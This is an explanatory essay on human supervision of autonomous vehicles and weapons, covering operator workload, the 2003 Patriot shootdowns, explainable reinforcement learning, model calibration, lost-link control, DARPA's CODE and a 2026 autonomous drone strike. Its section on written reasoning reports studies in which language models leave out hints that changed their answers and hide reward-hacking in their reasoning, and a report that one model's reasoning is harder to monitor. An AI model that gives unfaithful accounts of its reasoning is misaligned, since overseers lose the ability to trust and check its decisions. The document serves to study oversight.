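If a vehicle can work unattended for 9 minutes and each check takes 1 minute, an operator can manage ten vehicles. A fuller display that lengthens each check to 1.5 minutes reduces the number to seven. But if the display also shows the operator that she can safely leave each vehicle for 13.5 minutes, the number returns to ten. This calculation assumes that vehicles need attention one after another. If three need help at once, two have to wait, even though the average workload looks manageable.

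Army researchers developed RoboLeader partly to reduce this burden, by letting the supervisor deal with one agent instead of several robots. According to Wright and colleagues, studies have found that such agents can lower workload and improve awareness, but the benefits were uneven. In one experiment, people using RoboLeader completed missions faster but did not detect more targets. In another, performance sometimes fell at the highest level of autonomy. An intermediary saves the operator attention by distancing her from the individual robots, so she may be slower to notice a problem with one of them.

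Control rooms have faced a similar difficulty for much longer, since one crew supervises many automatic devices. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson tested transparency in a nuclear plant simulator. Their paper, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, concludes that transparency may be a powerful remedy when automation affects individual components in ways that operators cannot see. For example, an operator might see that a valve is closed but not that an automatic controller is holding it shut. The paper advises caution in extending the principle to automation that behaves more like an agent.

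This distinction also applies to vehicles. A label such as "slowed by collision avoidance" shows the operator which program is affecting vehicle 3. Explaining why a planner sent vehicle 3 instead of vehicle 5 is harder, because the answer depends on the other vehicles and on the planner's predictions. A design team that gets good results with labels still has to test explanations of the planner's choices separately.

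Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, say that operators need to understand and predict what a plant's automation does, while plant owners and regulators need to be able to trace its behaviour after a failure. A busy operator can do without the full trace during the shift, as long as the system records it.

### Long, quiet watches

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. More detail on the dial might not have helped, because the volunteers already knew what to look for and could see it.

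Reliable automation makes quiet watches more common. If a planner makes one serious mistake a month, its operator may check hundreds of sound plans between mistakes. Reliability also encourages automation bias, so operators can become complacent even when they have little to do.

Short experiments reveal little about this. The convoy sessions lasted about two hours after training, with regular suggestions and messages, yet five people fell asleep across the two experiments. The researchers excluded them, which is reasonable in a study of explanations, but the published averages therefore describe only people who stayed awake.

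Shorter shifts and regular changes of task are simple precautions. Teams can also insert practice events, as airport security services do when they project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. At the port, the software could occasionally show a fictional gap in coverage and record how long the operator takes to respond. It would have to reveal the exercise immediately afterwards and should never create practice targets on a console that can fire weapons.

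### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Several of these failures occurred together during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software sorts radar tracks into types of aircraft and missile. It had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, after the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

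The crew who fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They saw a track that the system had labelled as a missile, apparently heading for them. The aircraft had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its identification equipment had failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not get a wider picture of air traffic from other units.

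The British inquiry, published in 2004, found that Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on generic threats instead of those likely in Iraq, and not on spotting false alarms. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. It called for more operator control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown past Patriot batteries so often that even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

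John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, took the analysis further in *Patriot Wars* (2017) and earlier work. He argued that automation had turned crews from controllers into supervisors, but that the Army had not worked out what the new job required. Training relied heavily on routine drills, which taught crews to carry out the steps of an engagement quickly but gave them little practice at judging whether the system was right. Hawley also doubted that people could stay alert through long periods of monitoring. In his view, a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the procedures require of the operator.

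More detail about the Tornado's track would probably not have been enough, because it would have come from the same radar and supported the same label. The crew needed evidence from another source, or at least a clear statement of what was missing, such as "Classified as missile from flight path. No identification reply. No data from other radars." This message would have made the label look less certain without adding much to read. The decision would still have been hard, because a crew that waited to confirm a real anti-radiation missile could have died. A commander can ease that dilemma beforehand by restricting when a battery may fire on its own, or by keeping friendly aircraft out of its range.

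### Choosing what to leave out

The remedy for all of these failures seems to be showing the operator less information, or showing it at a better time. Each way of doing so depends on a person or program correctly judging what she can do without.

The simplest approach is to provide further information on request. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) compares operators who choose their own level of transparency with operators who have a fixed low or high level. Both comparisons are necessary because a display with optional detail could work better than a sparse one but worse than a full one. The main risk is that an operator asks for more only when she already suspects a problem. At the port, if fog made the cameras useless but the coverage indicator stayed green, she would have no reason to open the details.

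Alerts that flag only departures from the mission objectives can spare operators from having to ask for updates. Conlon and colleagues found that checks for surprise helped simulated robots, but this is only indirect evidence for alerts, because the checks prompted the robot to recalculate and don't show how well a person responds to an alert.

Alerts also become less useful when most of them are false. Suppose the port has one real departure every 200 hours and the software raises a false alarm every 10 hours. The operator then gets 20 false alarms for each real one, and she will probably start dismissing them. Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but the software would then miss more of the small departures that come before a large one. When there are no alerts, all may be well or the monitor may have stopped working. Showing when the software last checked each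 objective, and which sensors it used, would help her tell the difference.

Adaptive displays are designed to match the amount of information to the operator's condition. In Margondai and Mouloua's simulation, a display that gave fewer explanations as the user tired scored 7.8 for decision quality, compared with 6.4 for constant full explanation. But the simulation supplied the display with the user's exact mental state. A real display would have to estimate it, and Wright and colleagues' eye-tracking measures of workload did not agree with each other. A wrong estimate could remove an explanation just when the operator needed it for a difficult decision. Margondai and Mouloua also ask whether it is fair to give people with smaller working memories less information.

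Changing the display can itself be disruptive. An operator who looks back at the screen and finds a panel missing may not know whether the software hid it or the data link failed. Changes of control pose a similar problem in the cockpit. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) studies how handoffs and transparency affect workload, awareness and trust. A cautious adaptive display would shrink or move less urgent items instead of removing them, and would always show the mission's limits and which data are missing.

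Operators who know more from training need less information on the display. Training doesn't hide information from them, but it can teach them to ignore the wrong things, as the Patriot drills did. The convoy experiments suggest that ordinary instruction is not enough. Participants trained for about an hour and a half, had to score 90% on a test of the controls and symbols, and knew that RoboLeader was not completely reliable. Those who saw only its recommendations still accepted more than half of the bad ones.

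Crews therefore need practice with the system's mistakes as well as its controls. In an exercise, an instructor could give them a convincing reason based on an old report, a friendly aircraft that doesn't identify itself, or a missing data link that the display doesn't show. Some of the recommendations should be correct, or crews will learn to refuse everything. Puscas adds that operators of systems that continue to learn after delivery will need additional training to keep their understanding up to date. Without it, they may look for the mistakes the system made last year instead of the ones it makes now.

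## When the system is learned: are its stated reasons the real ones?

A rule-based planner and a neural network can put the same message on an operator's screen. Suppose the search drone turns east and the screen shows "re-routed: wind above limit". If the planner is rule-based, an engineer has written a line of code that rejects any route where the wind reading exceeds 40 km/h. The software can record that this line ruled out the western strip and display that record, so the stated reason comes from the same calculation as the decision.

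A neural network contains no such line. It passes camera images and instrument readings through a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the drone's behaviour scored well. The wind reading affects the result along with every other input, and no single weight stands for a wind limit. To find the reason for a decision, people have to either experiment with the network or build it from the start to calculate something they can read.

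*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes faithful explanations, which represent the model's actual reasoning, from plausible ones, which only have to convince people. Suppose the drone turned because it had learned to avoid glare on the water, and the sun was low in the west. The wind was also strong that afternoon, and the explanation software gave that as the reason. The operator believes it and reschedules the search of the western strip for just before sunset, when calm weather is forecast. The glare is then at its worst, so the drone turns away again and nobody searches the strip.

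### Ways to reconstruct a reason

The table lists the main methods and what each might produce for the drone's turn.

| Method | Input | Output | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting influential inputs | One decision, repeated with parts of the input altered | A camera image with the western water lit up | Shows where the network responded, not what it made of that area |
| Example situations | Recordings of many flights | Clips of the moments when the choice mattered most | Viewers have to guess what the clips have in common |
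| A simpler model | Thousands of the network's decisions | "Turns away when wind exceeds 38 km/h" | Can match the decisions by using a different cause |
| Reward split by objective | Separate rewards, chosen before training | Bars for finding the boat, saving battery and avoiding damage | The predictions behind the bars can be wrong |
| Counterfactuals | The same situation with something changed | "I would have turned back if battery were below 20%" | Leaves out other changes that would also have altered the decision |
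| Written reasoning | A language model's instructions and data | A paragraph of reasons | Can omit whatever tipped the decision |
| Reading internal representations | The network's internal activity, with labelled examples | A signal that the network has registered glare | The network may register glare without acting on it |

It is easy to read too much into highlights, usually called saliency maps. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute. The maps look essentially the same. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports an experiment in which people predicted a Pac-Man program's moves equally well from saliency maps and from plain screenshots. Atrey, Clary and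 Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers often drew conclusions from such maps that no observation could disprove. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, so a highlight on the western water would be a reason to rerun the scene in a simulator without the glare.

A simpler model can imitate the network well and still give the wrong reason. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) used decision trees, which are charts of yes-or-no questions, to imitate simulated rescue agents with 83% to 100% accuracy, depending on the agent and its behaviour. But if strong winds and low sun usually come together, a tree could predict nearly all of the drone's turns from the wind alone, even if the drone was turning because of the sun. Rudin makes the same criticism of ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to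 estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica's journalists fitted a model that used race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, their model could have reproduced the scores even if COMPAS never used race directly.

Counterfactuals are easier to check. An engineer can set the battery to 19% in a simulator, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the drone turns back. The changed situation has to be realistic, which rules out a nearly empty battery one minute after take-off. Another version changes the action instead of the situation. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) compares the average reward from a simulated jet's chosen action with the reward from each alternative, over 1,000 test runs. This can show that shooting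 scored better than turning, but not which feature of the situation led the jet to shoot.

### Splitting the reward by objective

Reward decomposition comes closest to what an operator needs, because it expresses a choice in terms of objectives. It applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much "reward" (points) as possible. Many such systems learn a function `Q(s,a)`, the total future reward they predict from taking action `a` in situation `s` and then carrying on as usual. They choose the action with the highest `Q`. If turning east scores 4 and continuing west scores 2, an operator can see that the drone will turn east, but not why east scores higher.

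Designers can instead keep the points for each objective separate, so that the network learns a value for each:

`R(s,a) = Σ R_i(s,a)`

`Q(s,a) = Σ Q_i(s,a)`

`R_i` is the immediate reward for objective `i`, and `Q_i` is the future reward the network predicts for that objective. The second equation follows from the first because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, but it holds only if every `Q_i` is based on the same future behaviour. If the battery value were based on the drone only saving battery afterwards, and the search value on it only searching, the bars would show rewards from two futures that can't both happen.

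Here are some invented values for the drone:

| Objective | Continue west | Turn east | East minus west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the boat | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Keep a battery reserve | −6 | −2 | +4 |
| Avoid damage | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Total `Q` | 2 | 4 | +2 |

The drone turns east although it predicts a better search in the west. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to present such a table. A reward difference explanation shows the last column, and a minimal sufficient explanation shortens it to the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. The battery's +4 is larger than the search's −3, so one line is enough: "Turned east to save battery, despite a worse expected search."

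The operator can now disagree with something specific. If a ship is waiting to recover the drone, the battery reserve no longer matters. Without that row, west scores 8 and east scores 6, so she has a reason to send the drone west. These totals are only approximate, because the remaining values still assume the drone will keep saving its battery. The points also depend on someone's decision about how much searching a given amount of battery is worth, which she may disagree with. The bars show the effect of that decision, but not whether the commander would accept it.

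A total also doesn't show timing. The 7 points for finding the boat could mean a good chance in the next ten minutes or a better one in two hours, which matters if someone is in the water. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the predicted reward by when the agent expects it. *TalkToAgent* (2025) combines both splits in a tool that answers questions in ordinary language. The tool uses a language model to divide up the code that calculates the reward, so an engineer should check that the division matches the real objectives.

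*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars with 124 people, none of them computer science students. Participants watched a program play a simple strategy game, predicted its choice at 14 points, and then described how it made decisions. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars for six kinds of gain and loss, and a fourth saw all three.

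Only the group that saw everything described the program significantly better than the group that saw just the game. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen the bars gave better descriptions than people who had not, while the advantage from saliency maps was weaker and not statistically significant. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the program predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. The program had learned these values while it was still trying actions at random, which sometimes meant hitting its own side, and it kept them after the random actions stopped. The values were wrong, but the bars showed them as the program used them, which an operator needs in order to correct a mistaken forecast.

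The bars did not reliably help people predict the next move. At three of the 14 points, the group with every explanation predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. People with every explanation also ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked which objectives a system puts first, a question closer to an operator's. They trained simulated cars with different priorities. One earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. After screening, 127 people judged the cars and another 159 judged Pac-Man programs. Some saw short videos, while others saw still images with reward bars. The researchers chose the moments either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks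 moments when the choice of action greatly affects the predicted reward.

Reward bars improved people's judgements in both settings, while HIGHLIGHTS helped overall only with Pac-Man. Small differences in priority remained hard to see. For the fast car, 18% of answers were right with random videos, 44% with bars and random moments, and 55% with bars and HIGHLIGHTS. Participants could answer that the car preferred one objective, preferred the other or was indifferent, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favoured the bars, because they come close to displaying the answer.

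The bars did not make people more confident or more satisfied. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from several kinds of explanation, and found no correlation between their accuracy and how easy they thought the task was. As in the convoy experiments, people's ratings were a poor measure of how much an explanation helped them.

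Designers have to choose the objectives before training starts, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, so they can't simply add the standard method to a finished system. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) describes a flying agent that has to land on a flat surface and away from crowds. Its reward divides naturally, but a reward for "good judgement" would be much harder to divide. The bars also show only that the drone expects 7 points from searching in the east, not what in the camera image led to that prediction, so *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines reward decomposition with saliency maps and an analysis of the agent's trajectories.

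### Written reasoning from language models

A language model can explain a plan, and many recent models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

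The AI company Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned the hints in less than 2% of cases. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation does not show that it is faithful.

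Other tests of the same DeepSeek model gave higher figures. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the model described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young measured 75%. He attributes the difference from Anthropic's result to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement.

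Young tested 12 models with openly available weights and found rates of faithful reasoning from 40% to 90%. The rates depended heavily on the judging method. A single language-model judge classified 70% of about 10,000 hint-driven answers as faithful, while a combination of keyword search and other judges classified 83% that way. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by one method (99%) and seventh by the other (68%). A buyer who required "90% faithful reasoning" would also have to specify the test.

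The kind of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged a claim of unauthorised access to the answer key 79% of the time, a professor's opinion 54% of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 36%. The professor's opinion is the closest to what an operator might supply. If an operator writes "I think this boat is a decoy" before asking for a plan, the model may follow her opinion and present the result as its own assessment, which she would then mistake for independent confirmation.

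Operators often see only the final message, which may leave out parts of the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, about 88% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the instructions told the models to select exactly one answer, so they may have left out the hint because nobody had asked for reasons. Either way, a planner's short message can be less informative than its reasoning, so a team investigating a mission will want the full text of that reasoning.

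Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests look for weaknesses that disappear as models improve. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A second language model sees an answer about one patient, say, and predicts the answer about another patient who differs in one or two details. It does this with and without the explanation, and the score is the share of its errors that the explanation removes:

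`gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)`

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that other models lack.

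However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An operator who had read only the first explanation would have expected the car to carry on both times.

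Predictive value is a practical standard for operators, but it doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. An explanation can predict well by naming something that merely accompanies the real cause, as the wind did in the drone's case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that every current test of faithfulness is a proxy, because nobody can observe the decision process directly, and that the proxies can disagree. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's output varies between runs, so one run is weak evidence, and that asking for an explanation can itself change the decision.

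A team can still run a simple check on its planner's stated reasons. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a word into the input, such as "secretly", and records whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. At the port, engineers could add "seen here last week" to a report about a boat. If the plan changes and the stated reasons leave out the sighting, those reasons are incomplete. The engineers would need to repeat the test many times to separate the phrase's effect from ordinary variation in the plans.

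Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity by training a small program, called a probe, to detect a particular piece of information in it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted, before a model had written a word, whether it would use a hint. The probes did this as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought. Probes are promising for engineers with access to the network, but someone has to decide in advance what to look for, because a probe trained to detect hints would not reveal that a drone avoids glare.

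Such checks may become more important. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and called the decline "substantial" in its safety card.

### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

Even without a reason, an operator could use a system that reliably indicated when it was likely to be wrong. A system's confidence is calibrated if it is right in 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence, and likewise for every other figure. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

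`ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − confidence|`

Suppose the port's system classifies 100 boats. It classifies 60 with 90% confidence and gets 54 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. It classifies the other 40 with 70% confidence but gets only 20 right, a gap of 20 percentage points. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.08. A system with a low error isn't necessarily useful. If one boat in ten is a threat, a system that gives every boat a 10% chance of being a threat is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator choose which to inspect.

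Engineers can often correct overconfidence after training. In temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, and choose the constant that works best on a set of test pictures. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) found that this worked on similar pictures, but that the gap between confidence and accuracy grew with more blur or distortion. If engineers choose the constant using pictures taken in clear weather, the network may still be overconfident in fog, because it makes more mistakes there and its confidence may not fall by the same amount.

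The problem is worse with objects of a new kind. A classifier that knows only fishing boats, tankers and patrol boats has to divide 100% of its confidence among those three, even when the camera shows an unmanned craft. When Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained to read handwritten digits, most of the methods they tried produced high-confidence predictions for images that weren't digits.

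Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, examined more realistic changes, such as a hospital's new scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Confidence was more reliable when they started from a large pre-trained model instead of from scratch, and when they combined the predictions of several models. For single models, including a few unrelated images when setting the correction also helped. But methods that improved calibration in new conditions often worsened it in familiar ones. A port team should therefore check confidence separately for fog, night and new types of boat instead of tuning the system once for all conditions, and treat the figure as unknown in conditions it has not checked.

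### Tested reliability or readable models

Some engineers would accept an opaque system if it had performed well enough in tests. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how, and a commander can't inspect a human pilot's brain either. On this view, a readable planner is worse than an opaque one if it misses more boats, and a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can do more harm than no explanation.

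Rudin takes the opposite position for high-stakes decisions, arguing for models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. She argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know when it is wrong. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. Three rules based on age and past offences predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

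Her most relevant argument for operators is that people need to know what information a system lacks in order to adjust for it. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't tell how far to adjust them. Operators with a fresh intelligence report face the same problem. If they can read the planner's rules, they can see whether it already allows for a possible decoy. Otherwise they may count the report twice or not at all.

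The evidence for Rudin's claim about accuracy comes mainly from data that already consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or the number of arrests. Nobody can write three rules that recognise a boat in a camera image. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, although she expects designers can build some readability into those models too. Her argument about imperfect explanations is also weaker than it seems, because operators routinely use imperfect instruments, and the models' explanations in Mayne and colleagues' tests were useful on average.

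Testing is also difficult because it requires many trials. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 missions, a team needs about 3,000 missions in a row without a failure. Those missions must resemble future ones. An enemy who studies the system will look for conditions that the tests left out, and the calibration results show that good performance on familiar data is weak evidence of good performance on unfamiliar data.

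For many missions, designers can divide the work. A neural network at the port could identify boats in the camera images, while a rule-based planner decides which vehicle to send, using the limits on coverage, time and fuel. The planner's stated reasons would then be its real ones. Only the identification would be opaque, and the operator could sometimes check it by comparing the network's label with the picture. Some risk remains, because if the network labels an unmanned craft "fishing boat, 97%", the planner will accurately report reasoning that is sound but based on a false fact. The display should therefore show the picture next to the label, and the system should save both.

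## Keeping track when communication is slow or lost

At the port, an operator can check the label "fishing boat" against the camera picture only if the picture reaches her screen. Distance, terrain or an enemy's jammer can slow or cut the radio or satellite link that carries it. The screen may then keep showing the last data it received. For example, Vehicle 4 appears to be at the gate although it left six minutes ago, and the coverage indicator stays green because the software is still using the old positions. The display therefore needs a time next to each item, such as "position at 14:02", and should change an indicator from green to "unknown" when its data are too old to support it.

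### How old the picture is

| Contact | What the operator knows about vehicle 4 | How old the knowledge is | What she can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Its position, camera picture, current task and reasons | About a second | Route, task and limits, or she can stop it |
| Delayed or intermittent | Its state at the last report, and a forecast from there | The delay, plus the time since that report | Only actions that come after her order arrives |
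| None | The plan, the limits and what it should do without contact | As old as the last contact, and ageing | Nothing on vehicle 4, though she can move other vehicles or warn people nearby |

Continuous contact takes a lot of staff. DARPA's *CODE*, which describes a programme to let one person supervise several aircraft, notes that most military drones of the time needed a pilot, a sensor operator and numerous analysts. A good link also doesn't guarantee good supervision. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate, which is more than one a minute around the clock.

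When contact is intermittent, both the operator's information and her orders arrive late. Suppose vehicle 4 reports every 5 minutes, messages take 30 seconds each way, and she needs 20 seconds to decide. If something goes wrong just after a report, her correction arrives 380 seconds later (300 + 30 + 20 + 30). At 18 knots, the vehicle travels 3.5 km in that time. If it receives orders only when it reports, the correction takes even longer.

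Aircraft cover more ground. The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of plywood and foam, has a top speed of 80 km/h and a range of 30 km, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, in *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI*. The distance it can travel between reports is:

`distance = speed × gap = 80 km/h × 5/60 h ≈ 6.7 km`

A limit on where a drone may fly, set before launch, can partly replace position reports when contact is lost. A drone flying at about 80 km/h that can turn in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres after 5 minutes of silence, and in a circle four times as large after 10. If it is restricted to a box of 2 km by 3 km, and stays there, the operator knows it is somewhere within those 6 square kilometres, however long the silence lasts.

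### What replaces live reports

An operator who expects to lose contact has to do much of her supervising before launch. She can step through the plan on a map, with forecasts for each objective, and then have the software simulate a lost link at several points along the route. She might find that a vehicle losing contact near the harbour wall would take a short cut across the ferry lane. This kind of preview covers only the situations somebody thought to simulate, so it can't replace limits on what the vehicle may do.

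Time limits are more dependable than limits on area or tasks. A time limit needs only a working clock. An area limit requires the vehicle to track its position, and a jammer that blocks its radio may also block satellite navigation. A task limit, such as "inspect only small boats", depends on the vehicle recognising small boats, and the confidence tests on unfamiliar images suggest it may not always do so. For a mission without contact, the operator should set a time limit that would be acceptable even if the other two limits failed.

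The operator also needs to set a rule in advance for what a vehicle does when it loses contact. It might return home, wait where it is, go somewhere with better reception, or carry on. Each option has a drawback. If all six port vehicles return home when they lose contact, anyone with a jammer can leave the gate unguarded. But the operator can't recall a vehicle that has misidentified a ferry if the rule is to carry on. She might therefore let vehicles that lose contact keep watching the gate but not approach any new boat.

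The rule also has to state when contact counts as lost. A link can fail in one direction, so that vehicle 4 still receives orders but its replies don't get through. The vehicle then carries on because it detects no fault, while the operator assumes it is returning home. Requiring each side to acknowledge the other's messages helps, because the vehicle can then detect when its own messages go unacknowledged.

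A weak link can still carry short messages: at 1,000 bits per second, a 25-character warning takes about 0.2 seconds to send, while a 100-kilobyte picture takes more than 13 minutes. The vehicle should first send whatever could change the operator's decision, such as a broken limit, a new plan or an objective that it can no longer meet, and leave routine readings and pictures for later. Regular "all well" messages would help her interpret silence, but every transmission can reveal the vehicle's position to an enemy.

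When contact returns, a full replay of the missing half hour would take too long to watch. A short summary is more useful:

"No contact 14:02–14:31. Inspected one boat, picture to follow. Gate unwatched 14:10–14:19. Stayed inside all limits. Second boat 3 km north: inspect?"

The summary puts the events beside the objectives and ends with the decision the operator can still make. The vehicle should also keep the full record, because its summary of its own conduct could omit a mistake it didn't detect. Before continuing, the vehicle needs an update from the operator, since the commander may have changed the objectives in the meantime.

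### CODE: several aircraft, one commander

In its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme, DARPA tried to supervise a team of aircraft over poor communication links. The aircraft would monitor their own condition, divide the work among themselves and send recommendations to a single mission commander, who would approve or reject them.

DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016) describes the prototype interface. A commander could circle several aircraft on the map, say "This is Group 1", then circle an area and say "Group 1 search this area". The software divided the search among those aircraft and gave their earlier tasks to the others. The researchers also worked on showing how a new plan might affect other mission objectives. Depending on rules set before the mission, the software either carried out the plan at once or waited for the commander's approval.

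Those rules matter most when the link fails. An aircraft that must wait for approval can't act, however urgent the situation, while one with permission to proceed acts on a decision the commander made before she knew the circumstances.

DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) reports that early flights at China Lake in California tested the software's architecture. Harder tests followed later that year at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests there with up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft. The aircraft began under a commander's supervision, then lost communications and satellite navigation for extended periods. They still searched for and engaged planned and unexpected targets protected by simulated air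 defences. DARPA reports that they "retained mission plan intent" without live human direction.

In the final demonstration in February 2019, six real aircraft flew with up to 14 simulated ones. The testers introduced virtual targets, threats and countermeasures over four runs. DARPA (2019) reports that the aircraft carried out their objectives even without communications or GPS.

The tests show that a team of aircraft can keep coordinating when its commander is out of contact, but they are weaker evidence that the commander can keep track of the team. DARPA's announcements give no failure rates and no measure of how well the commander understood events once contact returned. The mission team also followed the aircraft on a map from an operations centre beside the runway, which real jamming might have prevented. The test aircraft were also about a tenth as fast as those DARPA had in mind,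 which would travel about ten times as far during the same loss of contact.

CODE also makes aircraft less predictable. Before CODE, a drone that lost contact reverted to its last programmed mission, so an operator with a map and a watch could estimate where it was. A CODE aircraft can respond to a new threat or take over a lost teammate's task, which may save the mission but makes the aircraft harder to locate. As an aircraft gains freedom to adapt, the commander depends more on the limits placed on it.

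### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. It struck the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated the strike, drawing on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and the forensic investigators who examined the wreckage. They concluded that no person was steering the drone and that it chose its exact target itself.

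Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation by an independent Russian news site, sets out the investigators' evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. One was unencrypted, so experts could view its stored images of the terrain, which could have kept the drone on course. They also read its code, which they said showed what kinds of target its developers had trained it to recognise. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that these included propane tanks.

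The experts infer from this that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it looked for an object it recognised, probably the propane tanks. The missing antenna doesn't establish this because, as Rzeczpospolita points out, a drone without a link could simply follow a programmed route. The code is better evidence because it shows that such a drone could select a target, though not that this drone did so on 6 July.

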